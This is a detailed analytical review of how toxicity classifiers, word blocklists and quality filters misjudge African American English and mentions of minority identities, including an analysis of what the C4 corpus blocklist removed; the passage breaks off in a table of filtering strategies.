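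People who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. They were also slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, so the beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No attitude was significantly associated with finding the AAE posts offensive. White and Black participants also didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers.

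In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE, with six raters per post. Conservative participants rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and those with traditional values rated them as more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings was not quite statistically significant. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it says that people with racist beliefs were "more likely to rate AAE as toxic".

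The difference between the two studies may come from swearing. The AAE posts in the first study contained no vulgar words, while those in the second could. In the first study, the people who found ordinary swearing most offensive were also traditional and conservative, so such people's higher ratings of AAE in the second study could be partly a reaction to vulgarity. *Annotators with Attitudes* doesn't separate reactions to vulgarity from reactions to the dialect. Neither study measured how well participants knew AAE, so the claim that unfamiliarity is to blame has still not been tested directly.

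### Profanity or grammar

If classifiers react mainly to swear words and reclaimed slurs, AAE grammar itself may not raise a text's toxicity score. Davidson and colleagues took this possibility seriously because the n-word with a final "-a" appeared in 2.25% of their Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of their white-aligned ones. The word "b*tch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

They repeated their test on tweets containing either the n-word or "b*tch", and most of the gaps shrank. The classifier trained on the 2017 crowd-labelled data called 58% of the Black-aligned tweets with the n-word hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones, and labelled almost all of the rest offensive. The largest remaining ratio came from the 2018 classifier, which labelled Black-aligned tweets with "b*tch" hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. It put nearly all the other tweets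 with that word in the "abusive" category, so a filter that removed both categories would have treated the two groups almost identically.

The two words cannot explain the whole gap. The 2017 classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets. Even if no tweet contained both words and the classifier flagged every tweet with either one, removing those tweets would still leave about 19% of the Black-aligned tweets and 8% of the white-aligned ones flagged. Respelled versions of the two words and other swear words could account for some of what remains.

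Sap and colleagues made a similar check on the labels. They repeatedly recalculated the correlations between AAE and toxicity, each time leaving out all tweets with a particular word. The correlations barely changed, except that the one with "hateful" in the 2018 dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets with the n-word ending in "-a" or its plural. No single word therefore explains the other correlations, but profanity in general still might, because each recalculation still included tweets with other swear words.

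Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, addressed profanity more directly. They trained classifiers on the same 2017 and 2018 datasets using BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account and so can respond to grammar. In tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9, they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, which worked for about 6,000 tweets. The share classified as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Harris and colleagues also sorted AAE tweets by four types of grammar, including the markers that AAE speakers put before verbs. Because the classifications were similar for all four types, they concluded that grammar had little effect.

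Bose, Pandey and Fund broadly confirmed the finding about swear words in an independent replication, *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, although the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. The finding about grammar is less secure because it comes from comparing different types of AAE grammar. This is a weaker test than scoring the same sentence with and without the AAE form, such as "she at the library" and "she is at the library".

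Profanity and grammar can also overlap. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" functions as the pronoun "him", a use that Harris and colleagues discuss as a grammatical construction of AAE. Replacing "ass" with a milder word removes both the swear word and a feature of the dialect, so the sentence pair that Sap and colleagues used cannot show which of the two affected Perspective's score.

Part of the correlation between dialect and abuse labels may also reflect what people were tweeting about. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the tweets in the 2018 dataset by topic and found that some topics were both associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

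Together, the studies suggest that classifiers trained on these tweets respond more to particular words than to sentence structure. This is still a dialect effect when the words are inoffensive to the people who use them. The size of the gap should therefore vary with the amount of profanity in a corpus, so the ratios from Twitter cannot be applied to books, news or most web pages.

### Whether the gap persists

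The gap persists in at least one popular open classifier. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a freely available version of BERT trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The test used 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 tweets in white-aligned English, all from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white-aligned tweets. The average "identity hate" scores were much lower, at 0.046 and 0.005, but the ratio between them was much larger. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged more AAE tweets than white-aligned tweets.

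Ghimire reports the flagged shares as false positive rates, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. He admits this may not be true, so the shares are really removal rates. The two sets of tweets also differed in content, so comparing them doesn't support his conclusion that one group is silenced more for saying the same thing in a different dialect. His interactive demonstration includes matched sentences such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", but the benchmark didn't use them.

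The scores are consistent with profanity playing a large part. The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, but the mean was 0.28, so the higher-scoring half must have averaged more than 0.5. Particular words that sharply raise some tweets' scores would produce this pattern, whereas a small penalty on all AAE grammar would not. The model's separate obscenity score was also higher for AAE, at 0.19 compared with 0.08. Ghimire didn't control for swear words, so this evidence is only suggestive.

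The test is recent, but the model's documentation recommends a successor, which Ghimire had not tested. Much of the discussion still depends on older measurements. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), for example, bases its summary of dialect bias on the 2019 studies and the work on annotators' beliefs.

Developers can also ask a large language model whether a text is toxic. Evidence about dialect bias in this use is mostly indirect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score possible chatbot answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce answers people prefer. On matched texts in AAE and WAE, the models agreed with human preferences less often for the AAE versions, by 4% on average, and frequently gave those versions lower scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open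 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models tended to prefer a continuation in standard English even when the preceding text was in AAE, and the strongest trigger was the double negative, as in "ain't nobody".

Neither study measured toxicity, and a model that favours standard English may still classify an AAE sentence as harmless. But grammar apparently mattered little to the classifiers that Harris and colleagues trained, and these results make it risky to assume the same of a language model used to score toxicity.

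## Why mentions of minority identities are scored as toxic

A classifier can learn to penalise the word "gay" even if annotators labelled every training comment correctly. People use the word to abuse gay men and as an all-purpose insult. If much of the training text that contains it is abusive, the word predicts the toxic label, and the classifier gives a higher score to any sentence that includes it. This sampling bias comes from which comments are in the training data, whereas the annotation bias suspected for African American English (AAE) comes from how people labelled them.

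### How "gay" acquires a positive weight

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled comments, of which 100 are toxic and 900 harmless. "Gay" appears in 6 of the toxic comments and 4 of the harmless ones. A very simple classifier gives each word a weight that depends on how much more common it is in toxic comments than in harmless ones:

weight of "gay" = ln[(6/100) / (4/900)] = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6

Suppose also that "I", "am", "a" and "man" are equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments, so their weights are zero. To score a sentence, the classifier starts from the log odds that a randomly chosen comment is toxic, ln(100/900) ≈ −2.2, and adds the weights of the sentence's words. "I am a man" scores −2.2, a 10% probability of being toxic. "I am a gay man" scores 0.4, a probability of 60%, which is the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic (6 out of 10).

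As in the "finna" example, the model can shift some of the weight from "gay" to insults in the same comments. Suppose three of the six toxic comments also contain "idiot", and the other three say "that's so gay" with no other insult. Of the seven comments that contain "gay" but not "idiot", three (43%) are toxic, so "gay" keeps a positive weight. A model that uses word order could learn to tell "that's so gay" from "I am a gay man", but only if it has enough examples of both.

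These invented proportions are close to the real ones. In Jigsaw's own paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and reported how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column gives an estimate of the share of comments with each term that were toxic, based on those frequencies and the overall share of toxic comments in the test set, about 9.6%.

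| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

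The estimates for the rarer terms are rough because they depend on heavily rounded figures and few comments. For "gay", *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count of 868 comments in the dataset containing the word, of which 57.4% were toxic.

That percentage describes Wikipedia's discussion pages, not English in general. On a website for gay parents, nearly every use of the word would be harmless. A classifier trained on one site's comments can therefore be right on average about that site but badly wrong about a web corpus. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* treats the problem as selection bias, with the training comments as a skewed sample from a fairer distribution that the classifier should learn instead. This goal is reasonable, but most comment sections don't have that fairer distribution. In the Civil Comments data that Reichert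 and colleagues used, comments that mention an identity were more than twice as likely to be toxic as the others.

### Jigsaw's template test

Dixon and colleagues isolated the effect of a single word by inserting 51 identity terms into template sentences, similar to those Borkan and colleagues later used. One harmless template was "I am a <identity> person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "I hate all <identity>". Only the identity term changes within a template, so any difference in scores must come from that term.

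Dixon and colleagues trained the same neural network ten times, because results vary from one run to the next. For each run, they set the threshold so that false positives and false negatives were equally common on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The network separated toxic from harmless template sentences well overall, with an AUC of 0.95, but its false positive rate depended heavily on the term. The distances between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate added up to 74.13. This total must cover all ten runs, since each of the 51 terms could add at most 1 per run, so the average distance was about 15 percentage points.

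Adding harmless sentences containing the worst-affected terms to the training data reduced the total to 52.94, while adding the same amount of random Wikipedia text did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the mix of training comments caused much of the problem.

Word counts don't fully explain the false positives, though. The paper's chart of false positive rates seems to run from highest to lowest, with "queer" first and "bisexual" second, ahead of "gay". Yet "bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than in comments overall. Neural networks often represent words with similar uses in similar ways, so the model may have scored "bisexual" as more toxic partly because it is used like "gay". If so, developers can't find every affected term by counting words.

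The test sentences were also much simpler than most real text, and very short. Toxic comments in the training data tended to be short too, so the classifier may have scored these sentences higher than it would score the same words in a long discussion.

### Disability terms in real sentences

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, show how much sentence length can matter. They first tested short sentences. Perspective scored "I am a person" at 0.08 and "I am a tall person" at 0.03, but "I am a blind person" at 0.39, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. Jigsaw had already included "blind" and "deaf" in its template test.

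The researchers, who worked at Google, then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, nearly all of which refer to people with disabilities. Guidelines from three US organisations recommend some of these phrases, such as "a person with dyslexia", and discourage others, such as "a slow learner". On average, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 and the discouraged ones by 0.057.

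An average rise of 0.007 would push few texts over a threshold. Among the recommended phrases, those for blindness raised the score most (by 0.04), followed by those for deafness and chronic illness (0.03 each). The recommended phrases for epilepsy, cerebral palsy and limited mobility slightly lowered it. The paper says that all categories of disability are associated with toxicity, but its figures support this only for the discouraged phrases. Several of those are insults, such as "a cripple", so a higher score is partly justified.

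In the short sentences, changing "a person" to "a deaf person" raised the score by 0.36, more than ten times the average rise for deafness in the Reddit sentences. The comparison isn't exact, since one test replaced "a person" and the other a pronoun. But the identity term provides nearly all the information the classifier can use in a five-word sentence, while other words usually matter more in a longer one. High scores for short sentences therefore don't reliably indicate how many web pages a filter removes. They are more relevant to chatbot replies and comments, which can be that short.

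Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for a cause in the Civil Comments data. Of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The researchers then balanced the data so that toxic comments made up half of those that mention mental illness and half of those that don't. Even then, the comments about mental illness mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier might associate mental illness with toxicity partly because it often comes up alongside such subjects, but the researchers didn't test this. Other kinds of disability were each mentioned in fewer than 100 comments, too few to repeat the analysis, so the high scores for "deaf" and "blind" remain unexplained.

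### Drag queens and white nationalists

Classifiers can also mistake a group's style of conversation for abuse. Linguists have described how LGBTQ people use "mock impoliteness", insults that nobody takes seriously, to help each other cope with real hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

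This comparison is hard to interpret. A drag queen's account can score as more toxic than a white nationalist's because Perspective overrates joking insults, because it underrates politely worded racism, or both. A ranking of accounts doesn't separate the two errors. Some of the jokes may also be toxic by Jigsaw's definition, since a stranger might well find a mock insult rude even if the friend who received it did not.

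### Four uses of an identity term

A filter that relies on words without their context can fail to distinguish at least four uses of an identity term. The table shows how the simple word-count classifier scores an example of each, using the estimates from the Wikipedia data and assuming that all other words have zero weight.

| Use | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the group | "Nobody wants gay people here" | 58% |
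| Neutral mention | "Some people are gay" | 58% |
| Self-description | "I am a gay man" | 58% |
| Reclaimed slur | "I wish I had another queer coworker" | 48% |

The penalty on "gay" does help catch the abusive sentence, which contains no swear words. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives the real example of a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour. Perspective scored it 0.74. All the LGBTQ raters who saw it called it toxic, but none of the raters in a control group did. Whether the high score was correct depends on which raters a developer trusts.

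Removing the penalty altogether could therefore let some abuse through, but trained classifiers have also applied it to neutral mentions of identities. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic. Self-descriptions such as "I am a deaf person" are affected too.

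A person can easily tell the first three sentences in the table apart, so in principle a classifier could too. The reclaimed slur is harder to judge because whether it is acceptable may depend on who wrote it.

### Reclaimed slurs

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested this directly in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They picked out potentially non-derogatory uses of slurs in tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs, ranging from "queer", which is now widely accepted, to much harsher words.

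Six transgender and non-binary annotators took part, and two of them judged each text. They decided whether it would be harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, under which most kinds of harm, including the pejorative use of a slur, count only when the author is an outsider. Still, if the same sentence can be harmless from one author and harmful from another, a classifier that receives only the sentence must get one of the two cases wrong.

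Dorn and colleagues scored the texts with Perspective, the open classifier Detoxify, and the language models GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They report precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags). Together with the 15.5% figure, these give approximate false positive rates for texts by members of the group. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged about 80% of the harmless texts, Llama 2 about 70% and Mistral nearly 40%.

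The researchers then told the models that the author belonged to the group and gave them four worked examples with explanations. By the same calculation, the rates fell to about 37% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Llama 2 and 11% for Mistral, although Mistral now also missed most of the harmful texts. Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the results were still poor, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 improved greatly. This approach is of limited use for filtering because a developer rarely knows who wrote a web page.

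All these rates are probably higher than they would be for reclaimed slurs in general, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic.

Their most quoted result, stated in the abstract, is that the language models performed worst on texts with signs that the author belongs to the group, such as "some of us". This also needs qualifying because it is based on F1, which combines precision and recall and tends to fall when few texts are harmful, even if a model makes mistakes no more often. Every recall figure for these 464 texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, so only 15 of them can have been harmful. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the other 449, compared with about 80% of the harmless texts in the whole set. Perspective wrongly flagged about 18% of the 449, less than any of the language models did with a basic prompt. So the models made fewer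 mistakes on these texts, either because they picked up on clues such as "us" or because the texts were milder.

The choice of slur influenced the language models' scores too much. With the basic prompt, it accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

### Hateful text that passes

Relying on words also causes the word-count classifier to miss hostile sentences. If no word in "They should all go back where they came from" is unusually common in toxic comments, the classifier leaves the sentence at the starting probability of 10%, while "I am a gay man" scores about 60%. Any threshold low enough to remove the hostile sentence also removes the harmless one. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more politely worded hate will therefore also remove more harmless mentions of minorities.

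Researchers have found this pattern in Perspective. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examined comments that Perspective and human participants rated differently. Of the sampled comments that Perspective scored high but people found harmless, 82% contained profanity. Of those that it scored low but people found toxic, attacks on an identity were the largest category, at 39%. These percentages don't measure how often Perspective made mistakes. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) also reports that profanity was the strongest sign of a high score. Tweets that attacked a group without swearing received comparatively low scores, as did some that used racial slurs.

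In a test by Dorn and colleagues, toxicity classifiers often missed harmful texts even when they contained an explicit slur. Detoxify caught slightly less than half of the texts that annotators considered harmful when written by someone outside the group, and Perspective caught about 28%, judging by its reported precision and F1. In the same set of sentences, the classifiers also flagged some that were harmless when written by members of the group.

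Annotation can make this worse, because a classifier cannot learn to recognise hostility that its annotators overlooked. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* includes a comment whose writer hopes that a parasite carried by cats will drive a group of people to suicide. The comment contains no slurs or swear words. None of the control raters called it toxic, but all the LGBTQ raters did. Perspective scored it 0.43, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept it.

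### Whether newer classifiers still fail

There is little direct evidence on how classifiers from 2025 and 2026 handle identity terms. Ghimire's 2025 test of toxic-bert compared dialects rather than identity terms, and Dorn and colleagues tested language models from 2023 or earlier.

The errors on neutral mentions and self-descriptions are probably the least persistent. Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective and found that Jigsaw had considerably reduced these errors for "homosexual" by 2019. Developers can look for such errors with simple templates and add harmless examples to the training data. But templates reveal errors only on the terms that someone thought to include, and the scores for "deaf" and "blind" were high even though Jigsaw's list contained both.

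Politely worded hate seems to be a harder problem. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, an undated web page, describes a retest of toxicity classifiers on 20 examples from the drag queen study, ten of them harmless replies to abuse and ten of them polite but hateful. The classifiers had improved somewhat, but the set was still difficult for them. Large language models given a prompt based on a detailed definition of hate speech got roughly 70 to 80% right. They did very well when they reasoned step by step and the testers combined 12 or 16 attempts. The test was very small, though, and running a large model a dozen times per document would be expensive for a corpus of hundreds of millions of pages.

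Any filter that scores text without information about its author will probably continue to misclassify reclaimed slurs. A more capable model can make better use of clues such as the word "us", but many sentences contain no such clues.

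## What the blocklist removed from the C4 corpus

A blocklist has no threshold to set, so researchers can measure its effect by building the same corpus with and without it, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

### Building C4

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper that introduced a language model called T5, describes how its researchers made C4. They began with the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the text in such an archive is menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, so they cleaned it with a set of simple rules:

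- They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- They deleted lines containing the word "Javascript", which usually came from browser warnings.
- They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
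- When the same three sentences appeared in several places, they kept one copy.
- They kept only pages that a language-identification program rated at least 99% likely to be English.
- They discarded any page containing a word on the blocklist.

According to the paper, the researchers removed offensive language for the same reason they removed placeholder text and source code. They considered such text unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind, which included translation and summarisation.

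The word list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. It chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the answer was subjective, varied between cultures and was a best guess. It also invited readers to add words.

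An overly broad blocklist does little harm in search suggestions, because users can still type "sex" if the search box doesn't offer it. In C4, a single occurrence of the word removed the whole page. The list also contains an anti-gay slur, "porn", and the n-word with a final "-a", a form that many AAE speakers consider harmless.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary. Google's researchers derived the model's tokens from the cleaned text, which no longer contained the listed words. Dodge and colleagues report that T5 therefore has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

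### The corpus with and without the list

Dodge and colleagues published three versions of the corpus.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every rule except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The second and third versions differ only in the blocklist, so the blocklist removed about 30 million documents, containing about 42 billion tokens. Those documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the ones that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

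The comparison cannot show how much AAE the other rules removed, because those rules had already discarded about 700 million documents from both versions. Some of them may also have removed dialect text disproportionately. Blodgett and colleagues found that language-identification programs work less well on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, and C4 kept only pages that such a program rated at least 99% likely to be English. The punctuation rule would delete most song lyrics and many casual forum posts, whatever the dialect.

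### Topics of the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed. They used a program to sort the sample into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary, giving more weight to words that were frequent in one document but uncommon in the others. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

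If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the 30 million removed documents belonged to sexual clusters and about 21 million did not. But those 21 million were not all mistakes. The list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene text, and the paper's appendix mentions clusters of hate speech without giving their size. Clusters also group pages by subject rather than tone, so a page in a gaming cluster could be a harmless review with one swear word or a long stream of abuse.

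The result shows that the list was a poor detector of pornography, even though many of its words describe it. Pages about breastfeeding or sexual health were at risk of removal because they use the same vocabulary.

### Mentions of sexual orientation

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, comes down to comparing two removal rates:

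PMI = log(removal rate of documents with the mention / removal rate of all documents)

A value of zero means that documents mentioning a group were removed at the overall rate of 7.6%. If twice that share, 15.2%, had been removed, the value would be log 2.

The highest values were for "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", all above those for racial and ethnic groups. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the blocklist disproportionately removed pages about sexual orientation in general, not only those about minority orientations. Such pages are more likely than most to contain the word "sex".

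The search pattern for Black people also matched the colour, so a page selling black shoes counted as a mention. Such pages would lower the measured association even if the list had removed many pages about Black people, which makes the comparison with race less certain. Long pages raise the measured associations, because they are more likely to contain both an identity term and a listed word.

To check whether the removals were mistakes, Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents for "lesbian" and 50 for "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

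These figures support criticism of the list, but they also show that most of the removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, probably because pornographic sites use both words as category names. The samples are also small. Assuming 50 documents for each word, the plausible range for the share that was neither offensive nor sexual is about 13 to 35% for "lesbian" and 24 to 50% for "gay".

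The percentages are shares of the removed pages, not false positive rates. Calculating false positive rates would also require reading a sample of the pages that stayed in C4.

### Removal rates by dialect

For the third analysis, Dodge and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on the documents in both versions. The classifier estimates whose English a text resembles from its words. They gave each document the most probable of four labels.

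| Label | Removal rate | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The 42% removal rate for AAE documents is the best-known number in this literature, and it needs a small correction. The four original rates, weighted by the size of each group, imply that the blocklist removed about 6.3% of all documents, but the document counts give 7.6%. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier. They found 447,032 AAE documents in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in C4, a removal rate of 37%. The rate for all other documents was 7.6%. On these figures, the list removed documents labelled AAE about five times as often as other documents, not seven times as the original rates suggest.

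The 32% removal rate for documents labeled Hispanic-aligned English is much harder to interpret, because nobody has shown that the label identifies the English of Hispanic Americans. Blodgett and colleagues noticed that Spanish words had ended up in their model's Asian category rather than its Hispanic one. They were unsure what the model had learned about either group's English, so they analyzed only the African American and white categories. Dodge and colleagues still used the Hispanic category.

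Dodge and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they describe the removed documents as "associated with Black and Hispanic authors". They explain elsewhere in the paper that they measured dialect because identifying who wrote the web pages would be infeasible and ethically questionable.

### AAE speakers check the labels

Blodgett and colleagues thought it impractical to check the classifier's output by hand, but Deas and colleagues did so on C4. They recruited three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to judge whether each of 1,054 texts that the classifier had labelled AAE contained any identifiable features of the dialect.

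| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The annotators agreed fairly well on this question, so the low percentages don't come from careless judging. In every row, most of the documents had no recognisable AAE. Many were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, written to attract search engines. Others were in a different variety, including a text in Hawaiian Creole.

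The classifier was least accurate on the pages to which it gave the highest probability of AAE. This makes sense for a model that counts single words. Real AAE prose contains many words that all English speakers use, and these lower the probability. A page of rappers' names and song titles has few such words, so its probability can approach 1.

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, mostly because the texts did not seem to have a human author. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below".

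Song lyrics made up another part of the AAE text. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist. Deas and colleagues consider these figures minimums because their collection was incomplete and they could only match identical wording. But eight tokens is short enough that some matches may be everyday phrases that also occur in a song.

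### What remains of the 42% figure

The 42% figure, or 37% on the later count, is therefore the removal rate for pages the classifier labels AAE. Perhaps two in five of those pages contain any AAE, so the rate for actual AAE could in principle be far higher or far lower. If the blocklist had mainly removed spam about rappers, for example, it might have removed little AAE.

The human judgements suggest otherwise. The rate for actual AAE depends on where it is concentrated:

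removal rate of actual AAE = removal rate of labelled pages × (share of AAE among removed pages) / (share of AAE among all labelled pages)

Deas and colleagues found that AAE was more common among the removed pages than among those that stayed, so the blocklist removed pages with actual AAE at a higher rate than labelled pages overall. For example, if half of the removed pages and 38% of the remaining ones contained AAE (both figures are invented), the list would have removed 44% of the pages with actual AAE, compared with 37% of all labelled pages.

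The checks make the original finding less precise but do not change its direction. However, the annotators only saw documents that the classifier gave an AAE probability of at least 0.5. The table's counts add up to about 60,000 such documents, at most about a fifth of the pages labeled AAE. Nobody has checked the rest, which got the label because AAE was the most probable of four options, though none reached 50%.

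The other gap is AAE that the classifier missed. For instance, a long news article that quotes an AAE speaker for two paragraphs would probably count as white-aligned. The blocklist may have removed such pages at quite a different rate from pages classified as AAE.

### The AAE that stayed

The blocklist also changed which kinds of AAE a model could learn from C4. Deas and colleagues used a second program to search the labelled documents for 17 grammatical features of the dialect. All 17 were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the blocklist, but some declined more than others. The dropped copula, as in "he working", was the most frequent feature before the blocklist and much less prominent afterwards.

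A blocklist can't detect grammar, so documents with a dropped copula must have contained listed words more often than documents with other features. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect some AAE speakers more than others, since use of these features varies with region and class. They couldn't test this because they had no information about who wrote the documents. The feature-detecting program was also not designed for web text, so its counts are better for comparing the two versions than for estimating how common a feature is.

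In its favour, the blocklist removed many texts that AAE speakers would not want a model to imitate. The three annotators rated whether each AAE text reinforced stereotypes and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to write it. They rated texts from the version without the blocklist worse on both questions. Dropping the list would therefore bring back more AAE text, but also more caricatures of the dialect.

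However, the list was far from thorough. Of the AAE texts that stayed in C4, the annotators judged 28.9% inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many contained listed words with altered spelling (such as "fuk") or asterisks, which an exact-match filter does not recognise.

Both percentages are uncertain because the annotators' judgments differed widely. Deas and colleagues gave them no detailed definitions because they wanted personal reactions. On appropriateness, the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). On stereotyping, they agreed no more than chance would produce, so the 24.5% is an average of three people's different ideas of a stereotype.

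A text can also be unsuitable for a chatbot to write and still be useful for training. For example, "He gon fuk around & drown off this?" received the lowest possible rating for appropriateness but was rated as not stereotyping at all in the same annotation. A model trained without sentences like this may have trouble when a user writes one.

### How much of the scarcity comes from the list

AAE is rare in C4 even without the blocklist, so the blocklist is not the main reason for its scarcity. In C4, 280,604 of 365 million documents are labeled as AAE, or about one in 1,300. Without the blocklist, the count is 447,032 of 395 million, or about one in 880. Deas and colleagues give these shares as 0.07% and 0.11%.

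The blocklist therefore reduced AAE's share of the corpus by about a third, a large drop for one rule. But AAE would have been extremely rare even without the list. The version without the blocklist would need about nine times as many AAE documents as it has for AAE to reach 1% of documents. AAE is also rare in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus, at roughly 0.18%.

Most of the scarcity must come from earlier stages. C4's other rules may be partly responsible, and the classifier presumably misses some AAE on the web, just as it mislabels some other text as AAE. The most important reason is probably that people use AAE mainly in conversation, and Deas and colleagues note that transcripts of natural speech are not widely available online. Deleting the word list would add only about 166,000 pages labelled as AAE, many of them not in the dialect, so a developer who wants a model to handle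 AAE well would have to look for suitable text outside Common Crawl.

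## What classifiers and quality filters remove from later corpora

C4's word list dates from 2019. Developers have since turned to toxicity classifiers, quality filters and lists of banned websites, which may treat text by and about minorities differently than the word list did. Researchers can measure the word list's effects by comparing C4 with and without it, but the effects of newer filters are harder to measure because few developers publish what they removed.

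### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier searched their 55 technical reports for methods of keeping harmful text out of training data and found eight.

| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted text, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by an outside signal, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
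| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble reference text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Gemma |
| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | T5, Gemma |
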